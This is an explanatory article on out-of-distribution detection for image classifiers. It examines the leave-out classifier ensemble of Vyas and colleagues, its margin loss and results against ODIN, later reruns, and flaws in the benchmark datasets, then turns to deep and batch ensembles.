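| ViM | A virtual OOD logit | ID training features | They leave the subspace of ID features or have low logits | Fine-tuned CLIP encoder, where the energy score does better |
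| LogitNorm | The training loss | Labelled ID data | Excess logit length hides their low confidence | Scenes, for a CIFAR-100 classifier |
| Rotation prediction | An extra training task | Labelled ID data | The network misjudges which way up they are | Other upright objects, such as those in CIFAR-100 |
| Leave-out ensembles | Several classifiers, each with some classes set aside | Labelled ID data | They differ from known classes much as the left-out classes do | Expected for inputs that differ in some new way |
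| Generative likelihood | A separate model of the images | ID images, without labels | They get low likelihood | House numbers, for a model trained on CIFAR-10 |
| Negative labels | A pretrained vision-language model | Class names and a vocabulary; for TANL, a stream of test images | Some word outside the known classes fits them better | CT scans, for which the vocabulary lacks words |

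## How does an ensemble of leave-out classifiers work?

A classifier could learn to be unsure about unfamiliar images if its training data contained some, but engineers rarely know in advance which ones it will encounter. In a paper at the 2018 European Conference on Computer Vision, Vyas and colleagues proposed setting aside some of the known classes during training and treating images of those classes as OOD. If the classifier learns to be unsure about these images, it may also be unsure about real OOD images.

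A single classifier trained this way would be of little use alone, because it couldn't recognise the classes set aside during its training. The method therefore trains several classifiers, each with different classes set aside, and combines their outputs. The leading method at the time was ODIN, which applies temperature scaling and a small input perturbation to a single trained network. The leave-out ensemble adopts both techniques.

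### Splitting the classes

Vyas and colleagues randomly divide the N known classes into K groups, then train K classifiers. Classifier i treats group i as OOD and learns to tell the remaining classes apart. With K = 5, each classifier learns 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and treats the other 20 as OOD. For CIFAR-10, it learns eight and treats two as OOD. Each class is OOD for exactly one classifier and an ordinary class for the other K − 1.

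The paper's title uses "self-supervised" loosely to describe the classifiers. In self-supervised training, the labels usually come from the data without human annotation, as in rotation prediction. The leave-out method still needs a class label for every image, as ordinary training does. Only the second label, "ID" or "OOD", requires no annotation, because it follows from the random split. The method therefore needs no separate collection of outliers to train on.

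Each classifier goes through the same training loop:

1. Draw one batch of images from its ID classes and another from its left-out classes.
2. Update the network's weights to reduce the loss described below.
3. After each pass through the data, test the network on a small validation set of real OOD images. Save the version with the lowest detection error, provided its accuracy is within 2% of the best so far.

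The engineer uses the validation outliers in the third step to choose which version of the network to keep. The method therefore uses outside OOD data, although this data never changes the weights directly.

### The margin loss

The training loss depends on the entropy of the softmax probabilities:

H(p) = −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ

Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. It is 0 when one class has all the probability and log n when n classes share it equally. For 80 classes and natural logarithms, the maximum is 4.38.

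Let H_ID be the average entropy over the ID images in a batch and H_OOD the average over the left-out images. The loss is

Loss = average of −log p_y over ID images + β · max(m + H_ID − H_OOD, 0)

The first term is cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, for the correct class y. The second term adds a penalty unless the average entropy of the left-out images exceeds that of the ID images by at least the margin m. The constant β weights this penalty. Vyas and colleagues use m = 0.4 but don't state their value of β.

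Suppose the ID images have an average entropy of 0.3 and the left-out images 0.6. The gap of 0.3 is 0.1 short of the 0.4 margin, so the penalty is β · (0.4 + 0.3 − 0.6) = 0.1β. Training can remove the penalty by making the network's predictions more confident on the ID images, less confident on the left-out ones, or both. If the ID entropy stays at 0.3, the penalty is zero once the left-out entropy reaches 0.7.

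This is a modest requirement. A network that splits its probability 91% to 9% between two classes has an entropy of 0.30, and an even split gives 0.69. So a left-out image with its probability split evenly between cat and dog almost satisfies the margin, although its probabilities are far from uniform over 80 classes. The penalty also applies only to averages, so a few left-out images can keep confident predictions if others are uncertain enough to offset them.

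Vyas and colleagues tried making the entropy of the left-out images as high as possible and concluded that this leads to overfitting. They don't explain the mechanism, but a likely one is memorisation. The same left-out images return in every pass through the data, and without a cap the network can keep lowering its loss by learning details peculiar to those images that raise their entropy towards 4.38 but won't help with new images. With the cap, the second term stops affecting the weights once the gap reaches m, leaving only the cross-entropy term. If the gap later shrinks below m, the second term takes effect again.

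### Predicting a class and scoring an image

At test time every image goes through all K classifiers. Write Fᵢ(x; T) for the probabilities that classifier i produces at temperature T. The procedure has four steps:

1. Compute Fᵢ(x; 1) for each classifier and put the probabilities back in the order of the original N classes, with a zero for each class that classifier i left out.
2. Average the K lists and predict the class with the highest average.
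3. For each classifier, nudge the image in the direction that lowers that classifier's entropy: x̂ᵢ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ H(Fᵢ(x; T))), with T = 1,000 and ε = 0.002.
4. Run each nudged image through its own classifier and compute the detection score:

S(x) = (1/K) Σᵢ [max Fᵢ(x̂ᵢ; T) − H(Fᵢ(x̂ᵢ; T))]

A high score means that the classifiers are confident, so the detector accepts the image as ID. The nudge lowers the entropy, whereas ODIN's raises the top probability. Both rely on the assumption that ID images respond more strongly than OOD images.

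A made-up example with CIFAR-10 and K = 5 shows how the classifiers combine. It omits the nudge and uses T = 1 to keep the numbers simple. The two images are a dog and a house number. Any classifier trained on dogs gives the dog image a probability of 0.9 for "dog" and 0.1 for one other class, so its top probability minus its entropy is 0.9 − 0.33 = 0.57. A classifier that was not trained on an image's class spreads its probability 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 over three classes, so its score is 0.4 − 1.09 = −0.69.

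| Classifier | Left-out classes | Contribution for the dog | Contribution for the house number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Aeroplane, dog | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 2 | Car, cat | 0.57 | −0.69 |
| 3 | Bird, ship | 0.57 | −0.69 |
| 4 | Deer, lorry | 0.57 | −0.69 |
| 5 | Frog, horse | 0.57 | −0.69 |
| Average (detection score) | | 0.32 | −0.69 |

Only classifier 1 scores the dog as out-of-distribution, and the other four outweigh it. All five score the house number as out-of-distribution, so any threshold between −0.69 and 0.32 separates the two images. The ensemble also still classifies the dog correctly, even though classifier 1 gives "dog" no probability. The average probability of "dog" is (0 + 4 × 0.9)/5 = 0.72. Even if classifier 1 gives "cat" 0.4 and three of the others give it 0.1, "cat" averages only 0.14. With five groups, no class can average more than 0.8, but this limit is the same for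 every class, so it doesn't favour any of them.

A photograph of a wolf would be harder to detect. If the four classifiers trained on dogs all assign "dog" a probability of 0.9, the wolf gets the same score as a real dog. Leave-out training is supposed to prevent this. For example, classifier 2 learns to recognize dogs while the margin loss discourages confident predictions on cats, which may also make it less confident about other dog-like animals. The design depends on that transfer, but the loss doesn't guarantee it.

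The temperature changes what the score measures. Let z̄ be the average of a classifier's n logits and Var(z) their variance. When T is large,

max F ≈ 1/n + (z_max − z̄)/(nT)

H(F) ≈ log n − Var(z)/(2T²)

Only the second part of each expression varies from image to image. For a classifier with 80 classes, a top logit 16 above the average and a logit variance of 9, the variable part of the top probability at T = 1,000 is 16/(80 × 1,000) = 0.0002. The variable part of the entropy is 9/(2 × 1,000²) = 0.0000045, about 44 times smaller. The detection score at this temperature therefore depends almost entirely on how far the top logit is above the average. The entropy still matters for the nudge, which uses only the sign of the gradient, not its size. Lowering the entropy at this temperature amounts to increasing the variance of the logits.

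### Results against ODIN

The experiments used two image networks, DenseNet and Wide ResNet, with CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 as ID data and the classes split into five random groups. The OOD photographs were cropped and resized versions of Tiny ImageNet and of LSUN, which shows ten kinds of scene. Vyas and colleagues chose their settings on a separate scene collection, iSUN, and also shrank its 8,925 images to CIFAR size. The main comparison was with ODIN. They also retrained the ensembles with five random splits of the classes and reported the average and standard deviation. The table gives the FPR95 for CIFAR-100.

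| Network | OOD images | ODIN | Leave-out, main result | Leave-out, average of five splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 17.3% | 8.3% | 10.3% ± 1.3 |
| DenseNet | Tiny ImageNet, resized | 44.3% | 20.5% | 26.6% ± 4.2 |
| DenseNet | LSUN, cropped | 17.6% | 14.7% | 17.0% ± 1.3 |
| DenseNet | LSUN, resized | 44.0% | 16.2% | 20.2% ± 2.8 |
| DenseNet | Uniform noise | 0.5% | 79.7% | 38.8% ± 19.4 |
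| DenseNet | Gaussian noise | 0.2% | 38.5% | 82.2% ± 12.8 |
| Wide ResNet | Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 43.9% | 9.2% | 10.4% ± 2.2 |
| Wide ResNet | Tiny ImageNet, resized | 55.9% | 24.5% | 29.8% ± 5.1 |
| Wide ResNet | LSUN, cropped | 39.6% | 14.2% | 15.5% ± 1.4 |
| Wide ResNet | LSUN, resized | 56.5% | 16.5% | 22.5% ± 6.1 |
| Wide ResNet | Uniform noise | 0.1% | 99.9% | 47.7% ± 47.2 |
| Wide ResNet | Gaussian noise | 1.0% | 98.3% | 67.5% ± 44.3 |

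The ensemble beat ODIN in every comparison on photographs. With DenseNet, it reduced the FPR95 on resized LSUN from 44.0% to 16.2%. With a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, ODIN accepted between 17.6% and 25.5% of the images in each photo set, while the ensemble accepted at most 2.9%.

The 16 main results, covering two networks, two ID sets and four photo sets, are all better than the corresponding averages over five splits, though. This could be luck, since the 16 results come from only four ensembles, but the averages are the better guide to what a new user would get. Most of the advantage over ODIN remains with the averages. The exception is cropped LSUN with DenseNet and CIFAR-100, where the average of 17.0% is hardly different from ODIN's 17.6%.

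Each method had an advantage in the comparison. ODIN was tuned separately for each OOD set, while the ensemble was tuned only on iSUN. (iSUN is a convenient choice for a test on LSUN, however, because both contain shrunken pictures of scenes.) But the ensemble used five networks and ODIN used only one. Averaging several networks often helps even when all of them learn every class, and Vyas and colleagues didn't test such an ensemble, so we can't tell from their table how much of the gain comes from leaving classes out.

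The training and the test also differ in where their OOD images come from. The left-out classes used in training come from the same collection as the ID classes, so the network has to respond to what an image shows. All the OOD photographs in the test come from other collections, and the network could detect them by differences in cropping or image quality. ODIN did poorly on held-out CIFAR-100 classes. The same test would have been an obvious one to try here, but the paper doesn't report it.

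Leaving out classes didn't reduce classification accuracy much. The DenseNet ensemble misclassified 5.0% of CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 4.5% for an ordinary DenseNet. On CIFAR-100 the ensemble did better, with an error rate of 19.9% against 22.3%, though both comparisons are again between five networks and one.

### Why does pure noise get through?

The noise results are very poor. Uniform noise gives each colour value of each pixel a random number between 0 and 1. Gaussian noise draws the values from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and variance 1, then clips them to the same range, which leaves about 62% of them at exactly 0 or 1. Neither looks like a photograph, and ODIN rejected at least 99% of both kinds in every test. The Wide ResNet ensemble trained on CIFAR-100, however, accepted 99.9% of the uniform noise and 98.3% of the Gaussian noise. Vyas and colleagues call their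 method "slightly worse" on noise, which understates the gap. The failure matters because they list sensor failures among the things a detector must catch, and a failing camera could easily produce noise.

A plausible cause is that the margin loss raises the entropy of the network's predictions only on photographs of objects. Noise differs from the known classes in a way that no left-out class does, so training does not push the network toward high entropy on noise. Whether the entropy is high anyway depends on chance details of training.

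The spread across random splits fits this explanation. For uniform noise with Wide ResNet and CIFAR-100, the FPR95 averaged 47.7% with a standard deviation of 47.2 points. Percentages can only vary that much if the ensembles from some splits reject nearly all the noise and those from others accept nearly all of it. An engineer who trained one ensemble would have to test it on noise to know which kind it was.

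FPR95 somewhat exaggerates the swings. The DenseNet ensemble for CIFAR-100 accepted 79.7% of uniform noise images at the usual threshold, yet its AUROC was 92.0%, so a random noise image usually scored lower than a random ID image. This can happen if the noise images have almost identical scores just above the threshold. A slight shift in the threshold or the scores would then turn a very bad FPR95 into a very good one. This is still a problem for the detector, since a user has to pick some threshold.

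The two noise labels may also have been swapped between the paper's tables. For Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, the main result on uniform noise is 16.4%, but the average over five splits is 0.75%, with a standard deviation of 1.24 points. The Gaussian average, 31.5% ± 34.0, fits 16.4% much better. The DenseNet figures for CIFAR-100 also agree once the labels are exchanged. In any case, most of the noise failures disappeared when Techapanurak, Suganuma and Okatani (2019) reran the method for *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity*.

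### Which parts of the method matter?

Vyas and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time, using DenseNet with CIFAR-100 as the ID data and iSUN as the OOD data. They also used iSUN to choose the settings, so the absolute numbers are probably too good. Because the settings suit the full method, removing a part may look more harmful than it is. For example, a variant might have done better with a nudge of a different size.

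| Version of the method | FPR95 | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method, 5 random groups | 22.95% | 95.69% | 80.01% |
| 3 groups | 32.37% | 93.50% | 76.41% |
| 10 groups | 28.71% | 94.48% | 81.94% |
| 20 groups | 23.85% | 95.49% | 82.33% |
| 5 groups chosen by hand | 40.16% | 91.57% | 79.79% |
| No cap on the entropy gap | 50.70% | 88.26% | 72.99% |
| An extra "OOD" class in place of the entropy term | 84.09% | 68.96% | 54.18% |
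| No input nudge | 53.51% | 90.75% | 80.32% |
| Temperature of 1 | 38.57% | 91.44% | 80.01% |
| Top probability alone in the score | 22.71% | 95.65% | 80.01% |
| Entropy alone in the score | 37.00% | 93.33% | 80.01% |

**The loss.** Removing the cap more than doubles the FPR95 and lowers accuracy by seven points, which supports the authors' warning about overfitting. They also call the margin loss the major factor in the improvement over ODIN. The ablations only partly support this, because removing the cap harms AUROC and accuracy more than removing the nudge does but raises the FPR95 slightly less.

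The variant with an extra class labels all the left-out images "OOD" and trains with cross-entropy alone. Its result is hard to interpret, because an accuracy of 54% is so far below what an ordinary network achieves that something besides the choice of loss may have gone wrong. Class imbalance may have contributed, since the extra class contains 20 times as many images as any other. The detector's score may also have counted the "OOD" class. In that case, an image the network confidently put in that class would have a high top probability, and the detector would treat it as familiar. The paper doesn't specify whether the score excluded the class.

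Without the nudge, the FPR95 on iSUN rises from 22.95% to 53.51%. ODIN with a single DenseNet had an FPR95 of about 44% on the two resized photo sets. Those sets differ from iSUN, so the comparison isn't direct, but it suggests that five leave-out classifiers without a nudge would have had little or no advantage over one ordinary network with ODIN. Of the nudge sizes tried, ε = 0.002 gave the lowest FPR95 on iSUN, compared with 25.74% at 0.00125 and 29.07% at 0.003. The ablation doesn't show how well 0.002 suits other OOD images.

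In the same experiment, accuracy declines steadily as ε grows, from 80.32% without a nudge to 79.97% at 0.003. But the published algorithm predicts the class from the original image, so ε shouldn't affect accuracy. The experiments perhaps used the nudged image for both class prediction and out-of-distribution detection. The effect is too small to matter in practice.

Raising the temperature helps most at first. The combined score's FPR95 falls from 38.57% at T = 1 to 27.84% at T = 10 and 24.44% at T = 100, while going from 1,000 to 5,000 changes it by only a quarter of a percentage point. The top probability alone has a slightly lower FPR95 (22.71%) than its combination with entropy and nearly the same AUROC, although the paper credits the combination with the best result. The approximation above predicts this, since the entropy barely varies at T = 1,000. A simpler version of the method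 could therefore drop the entropy from the score with no measurable loss. At T = 1, however, the entropy dominates the sum because it can range from 0 to 4.38, while the top probability can't exceed 1. The combined score's FPR95 is therefore much closer to that of entropy alone (36.23%) than to that of the top probability alone (50.52%).

Using more groups has two opposite effects on detection. With three groups, a third of the classifiers were trained without the class of any given known image, which lowers that image's score. With 20 groups, only one classifier in 20 was, but each classifier has only five left-out classes to learn from. Five groups gave the lowest FPR95, which fits the expectation that a middle number works best, but ten groups did worse than either five or 20. There is no obvious reason for that, and chance is the more likely explanation. On the resized photo sets, the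 standard deviation between random splits was roughly three to four points for the same network and ID data, so a six-point difference between two single splits is unremarkable. Accuracy rises more consistently with the number of groups because a larger share of the classifiers is trained on each class, but there are also more networks to train and run.

**Random or manual groups.** For the manual split, Vyas and colleagues sorted the classes by meaning and then spread each family of similar classes across the five groups. If the five kinds of tree in CIFAR-100 form a family, for instance, each classifier learns four of them and treats the fifth as OOD. The manual split gave an FPR95 of 40.16%, much worse than the 22.95% for a random split. Perhaps an oak is a poor substitute for an outlier when the network also has to be confident about maples. Training then requires opposite responses to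 similar images, which the network may achieve by memorising individual pictures.

This explanation is doubtful because a random split isn't very different from the manual one. A random group of 20 classes contains exactly one of the five trees about 42% of the time, none about 32% of the time, and two or more about 26% of the time. It would be surprising if that much variation changed FPR95 by 17 points. The gap is larger than the usual spread between random splits, so it may well be real, but the only evidence is from one manual split and one OOD set. The authors also didn't try the opposite design, in which similar classes stay together.

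### Later uses of left-out classes

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023) tried that design in *Split-Ensemble*. They also reverse the proportions, so that each submodel learns only the classes in its own group and treats all the others as OOD. Only one submodel learns each known class. They group similar classes together because they expect a submodel to find a general boundary more easily if its own classes lie close together and far from the others. CIFAR-100 comes with such groups, and for CIFAR-10 the method clusters the classes by their average features. Chen and colleagues report that an experiment with different groupings supported grouping by similarity, which agrees with the poor result of the manual split.

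Split-Ensemble also reintroduces the extra "OOD" class. For a submodel that classifies 20 of 100 classes, the training target for an image from the other 80 is a probability of 0.01 for each of the 20 classes and 0.80 for the extra class. The loss gives the extra class less weight per image, because it has 80 times as much data as any other class. With these changes, an explicit OOD class seems to work. The mean AUROC was 2.2% higher than a single network's with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and 8.1% higher with CIFAR-100. The submodels share their early layers to reduce computation, as Vyas and colleagues had suggested for their own method.

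The leave-out ensemble's inventors also left its dependence on iSUN unresolved. In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) use left-out classes to solve the same problem for post-hoc detectors. They leave out some classes at random, train a network on the rest with no special loss, and repeat this with new random choices. Then they search for the detector settings that best separate left-out images from ID images on average over all these networks. They use the leave-out networks only for this tuning, and apply the resulting settings to the original network, which was trained on every class.

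The left-out classes now determine a few settings instead of millions of weights. ReAct and ASH, the two activation-shaping methods, have only one setting each. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, ASH had an average near-OOD AUROC of 78.0% when its setting was chosen using left-out classes, and 75.3% when it was chosen using OpenOOD's validation outliers. For ReAct the figures were 87.5% and 87.1%. These differences are no larger than the variation between training runs, so the left-out classes did about as well as real outliers.

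Left-out classes worked less well for PLF, a shaping method with seven settings. Its near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 86.8% with left-out classes and 89.7% with real outliers, and its far-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K was 91.9% against 95.3%. Mondal and colleagues describe the overall loss of performance as not appreciable, but a loss of about three points is noticeable on these benchmarks. On the near-OOD sets for ImageNet-1K, left-out classes did better, with 78.1% against 76.8% for real outliers. One would expect left-out classes to help most there because, like the near-OOD images, they come from the same kind of photographs as the known classes.

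## Do the leave-out results hold up in later tests?

In 2019, Techapanurak and colleagues reran the leave-out ensemble to compare it with their own detector, and closely reproduced the original results. They also tried it on more kinds of images, and it did badly on one, photographs of house numbers. They found that some of the standard test images had a black frame, which made them easier to detect.

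### The 2019 rerun

The rerun kept the original design, with five networks per ensemble, CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 as ID data, and iSUN for choosing the settings. It used public code from the GitHub user YU1ut, which one of the original authors had suggested. Techapanurak and colleagues added test sets of house numbers (SVHN), food (Food-101), and greyscale images of digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and printed letters (NotMNIST) to the original ones. For CIFAR-100, they also used STL-10, which has ten classes of animals and vehicles.

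Their own detector changes the classifier's last layer. An ordinary logit grows with the length of the feature vector f. A cosine classifier uses only the angle between f and the weight vector wᵢ of each class:

cos θᵢ = wᵢ·f / (‖wᵢ‖ ‖f‖)

Doubling every activation leaves these cosines unchanged. During training, the network multiplies them by a scale it predicts for each image, then applies the softmax. At test time, the largest cosine is the detection score, so no detection settings need tuning on OOD images. For a fair comparison with leave-out, Techapanurak and colleagues averaged the cosines of five such networks, each trained on all the classes from a different random start.

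The table gives the AUROC with DenseNet and CIFAR-100. The last column is the average over five ordinary networks, each scored separately with the MSP.

| OOD images | Leave-out, 2018 | Leave-out, rerun | Cosine ensemble | MSP, one network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 98.43% | 99.00% | 98.78% | 83.70% |
| Tiny ImageNet, cropped, frame removed | – | 96.79% | 98.30% | 79.32% |
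| Tiny ImageNet, resized | 96.27% | 97.80% | 98.60% | 77.07% |
| LSUN, cropped | 97.37% | 97.05% | 97.80% | 82.92% |
| LSUN, cropped, frame removed | – | 90.75% | 96.74% | 78.46% |
| LSUN, resized | 97.03% | 98.37% | 98.38% | 78.44% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | – | 75.79% | 98.22% | 77.36% |
| Food-101 | – | 92.39% | 93.76% | 84.38% |
| STL-10 | – | 96.34% | 92.04% | 76.53% |
| MNIST | – | 99.27% | 97.35% | 81.56% |
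| Fashion-MNIST | – | 99.66% | 99.64% | 88.52% |
| NotMNIST | – | 98.07% | 96.97% | 79.97% |

Both papers tested two networks, each with two in-distribution sets, on the same four photo sets, which makes 16 comparisons. The rerun's AUROC was within two points of the original in all of them, higher in nine and lower in seven. So the published results on those images don't depend on one lab's training runs.

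Leave-out did badly on the house-number images of SVHN. With CIFAR-100, its AUROC was 75.8% with DenseNet and 76.3% with Wide ResNet, while the cosine ensemble reached 98.2% with both. Both ensembles had five networks, so ensemble size can't explain the gap. Even the MSP of a single ordinary network did slightly better than leave-out, at 77.4% and 79.8%. The gap was smaller with CIFAR-10, where leave-out scored 94.4% and 91.8% and the cosine ensemble at least 99.5%. SVHN images are already 32 × 32 pixels and have neither of the defects described below, so this looks like a real weakness of the method.

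Leave-out beat the cosine ensemble on some sets. On STL-10 it led by about four points with both networks, and on MNIST by about two. The STL-10 result is what the design would predict, because the left-out CIFAR-100 classes are also photographs of objects, including many animals and vehicles. (STL-10's trucks overlap with CIFAR-100's pickup trucks, so a few of its images arguably aren't OOD.)

The difference between house numbers and the left-out classes isn't enough to explain the failure on SVHN as well, because MNIST's handwritten digits look nothing like those classes either, and leave-out detected them almost perfectly. Leave-out may respond to sharp edges and strong contrast, which MNIST has and many blurry house numbers lack, but the rerun doesn't test this.

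Techapanurak and colleagues copy the AUROCs that Vyas and colleagues reported for uniform and Gaussian noise, but with the two labels swapped for every combination of network and ID data. This fits the suspicion that Vyas and colleagues mixed up their noise labels somewhere, though it could also be a copying error.

The results on the two kinds of noise are safer to interpret together. With Wide ResNet and CIFAR-100, the original ensemble accepted at least 98% of each kind, while the rerun's ensemble accepted none. With DenseNet, the rerun still accepted about a third of one kind. The original results on noise varied enormously between random splits of the classes, so the rerun may simply have used better splits.

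### The black frame

Many papers, including the one on leave-out, used cropped Tiny ImageNet and LSUN images from the files that Liang and colleagues released with ODIN. Those images measure 36 × 36 pixels, while CIFAR images measure 32 × 32. Techapanurak and colleagues found that the extra pixels form a black frame, two pixels wide, around every picture. They think the frame was a mistake. As they note, a framed photograph can still be a valid OOD image, but the frame makes the task easier because a detector can succeed by responding to the border alone.

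They removed the frames and repeated the tests. With DenseNet and CIFAR-100, leave-out's AUROC on cropped LSUN fell from 97.05% to 90.75%. They don't report FPR95, but their accuracy figures imply that it rose from about 16% to 45% if the test has equal numbers of ID and OOD images. With Wide ResNet, the AUROC fell from 95.4% to 87.7%. The drop on cropped Tiny ImageNet was smaller, about two to three points with CIFAR-100.

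The cosine ensemble lost only about one point on cropped LSUN, so most of leave-out's loss can't come from the images becoming harder for every detector. Leave-out apparently lost more because it had relied on the frame.

Removing the frame also lowered ODIN's AUROC on cropped LSUN, from 94.7% to 87.9% using one DenseNet tuned on images from the test set. The frame had therefore inflated both methods' scores in the original comparison. Without it, leave-out still leads ODIN by about three points with DenseNet, but the two are nearly level with Wide ResNet (87.7% against 88.1%).

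### Artefacts in the resized images

The other half of the original photo sets has a different defect. Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020) showed in *CSI* that the resized LSUN and Tiny ImageNet images contain artificial noise from a faulty resizing procedure. Shrinking a photograph properly means blending neighbouring pixels. A program that only keeps every eighth pixel, for example, produces jagged edges and speckle that a normal small photograph doesn't have.

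To show how much this gives away, Tack and colleagues built a detector with no neural network at all. It adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixel values:

TV(x) = Σ (xᵢ − xⱼ)², over neighbouring pixels i and j

In a row of three pixels with values 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the squared differences between neighboring pixels total 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. If the middle pixel is 0.8 instead, the total is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. The detector flags an image if its total is far above or below the average for the training images.

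With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, this detector had an AUROC of 95.7% on resized LSUN and 90.5% on resized Tiny ImageNet. The MSP of a trained classifier scored lower, at 90.7% and 88.3%. Tack and colleagues then made new versions of both sets with a correct resizing function, and the pixel detector dropped to 44.1% and 52.8%, about as good as guessing. The classifier's MSP fell much less, to 87.5% and 87.4%. The new sets also contain newly drawn images, but it is hard to see what other than the resizing could make such a crude score drop so far.

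Zhang and colleagues cite this work as their reason for excluding both resized sets from OpenOOD v1.5, which still uses a different version of Tiny ImageNet. In the CIFAR-100 tests, leave-out's largest gains over ODIN were on the resized sets. With DenseNet, its AUROC was about 5.5 points higher than ODIN's on each of them, but only 1.3 and 0.6 points higher on the cropped sets.

ODIN was tested on the same flawed images, so the artefacts account for leave-out's lead only if leave-out exploits them better. This is plausible because leave-out was tuned on iSUN, which comes from the same release and also consists of shrunken photographs. If iSUN has the same artefacts, the tuning would have favoured networks that detect them. Tack and colleagues didn't examine iSUN or run leave-out on their corrected sets, and leave-out isn't among the methods in OpenOOD v1.5's main results.

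The cropped images with the frame removed are a better guide because they haven't been shrunk. On those from Tiny ImageNet, leave-out had an AUROC of 96.8% with DenseNet and CIFAR-100, against 79.3% for the MSP. So the method does detect photographs of unfamiliar objects even when the images have neither defect.

### Tuning on one outlier set and testing on others

A detector can also look too good because its settings suit the test set. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, proposed a procedure to prevent this:

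1. Train a classifier on the ID data.
2. Choose the detector's settings and threshold so that it best separates ID images from one outlier set.
3. Measure its accuracy on ID images and a different outlier set, giving each equal weight.
4. Repeat with every compatible combination of data sets and average the results.

Shafaei and colleagues trained an ordinary two-class network to separate ID images from one outlier set. It was almost perfect on new images from those two sets, but its average accuracy fell to 68% when the outliers came from a third set, where guessing gives 50%. ODIN did best on larger and more varied images, but its average accuracy was still below 80%. Leave-out classifiers run a similar risk because all their training outliers are photographs of objects from the same collection.

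Vyas and colleagues had already met part of this standard by tuning leave-out on iSUN alone. But they didn't try other tuning sets, and Shafaei and colleagues want tuning and test outliers to be as dissimilar as possible, which iSUN and LSUN are not. Repeating the test with other tuning sets would take more work for leave-out than for ODIN, because leave-out also uses the tuning set to help choose its networks.

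Shafaei and colleagues cite leave-out but don't test it. Techapanurak and colleagues ran a version of the procedure, using AUROC in place of accuracy, on the MSP, ODIN, the Mahalanobis score and their cosine classifier. They left out the leave-out ensemble here too, but their ODIN results allow a fairer comparison than the original one. The table again uses DenseNet and CIFAR-100, with the frames removed. (The caption of their results describes each row as a tuning set, but the MSP figures, which involve no tuning, show that it is the test set.)

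| OOD images | ODIN, tuned on the test set | ODIN, tuned on other sets | Leave-out, tuned on iSUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 88.54% | 86.48% | 96.79% |
| LSUN, cropped | 87.89% | 84.87% | 90.75% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 91.60% | 80.18% | 75.79% |
| Food-101 | 90.82% | 83.91% | 92.39% |
| STL-10 | 85.41% | 83.14% | 96.34% |
| MNIST | 97.57% | 96.09% | 99.27% |

ODIN scores 11 points lower on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, when it can't tune on that dataset, so the original comparison did give ODIN an advantage. Leave-out beats the fairly tuned ODIN on every set in the table except SVHN. The same is true with Wide ResNet, where ODIN's AUROC on SVHN is 83.1% and leave-out's is 76.3%. With CIFAR-10, leave-out is ahead on SVHN too.

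The comparison still somewhat favours leave-out. ODIN's figures are averaged over good and bad tuning sets, including pure noise, while leave-out always used iSUN, which may be a good choice for photographs. For the Mahalanobis score, iSUN was among the best tuning sets when the test images were resized Tiny ImageNet, but MNIST and NotMNIST were better when the test images were pictures of clothing. Leave-out also used five networks, while ODIN used only one.

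## What does leaving classes out add to an ordinary ensemble or to real outlier data?

The leave-out method combines several networks with stand-in outliers, but each also works without the other. An engineer can train several networks on all the known classes, or train one network to be unsure about a collection of real outlier images. Vyas and colleagues did not compare their ensemble with either approach, so the evidence on what leaving classes out adds comes mostly from other people's experiments.

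### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble consists of M networks with the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights. At test time the ensemble averages their probabilities:

p̄(x) = (1/M) Σₖ pₖ(x)

The networks end training with different weights. Their predictions mostly agree on images similar to the training data, because training constrains their predictions on such images, but they can differ on unfamiliar ones. Disagreement can therefore indicate an unfamiliar input.

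To measure it, Gillis, Spadon and colleagues (2026), in *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles*, use a standard formula that splits the entropy of the averaged prediction into two parts:

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σₖ H(pₖ) + disagreement

The first part is the average entropy of the individual networks. The remainder is zero when all the networks give the same probabilities and grows as they diverge. Two networks that distinguish cats from dogs show the difference.

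| Image | Network 1 (cat, dog) | Network 2 (cat, dog) | Total | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| B | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| C | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |

Images A and B have the same averaged prediction, so the MSP of the average is the same for both. A could be a blurry picture that might show either animal, while B is what an unfamiliar input should look like if the idea behind ensembles is right. But C could be a wolf that both networks misclassify as a dog in the same way, and averaging can't reveal an error that all the networks share.

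The leave-out score averages each classifier's top probability and entropy, and does not include disagreement between classifiers. This is sensible because leaving classes out creates disagreement about familiar images. In the earlier five-classifier example, the classifier trained without dogs disagrees with the other four about every dog. The disagreement on an ordinary dog image is about 0.4, slightly more than on image B.

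### When cheap ensembles lose their diversity

Training and running M networks costs M times as much as one, so researchers have looked for cheaper versions. Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, compared two of them with a deep ensemble. MC dropout runs one network several times, switching off a different random set of activations each time. BatchEnsemble gives all its members the same weight matrix W in each layer and adjusts it with two short vectors per member:

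Wₖ = W ∘ (rₖ sₖᵀ)

The symbol ∘ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so member k has its own multiplier for each row and each column of W. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, four separate networks need about 1,050,000 weights, while a four-member BatchEnsemble needs about 266,000, barely more than a single network.

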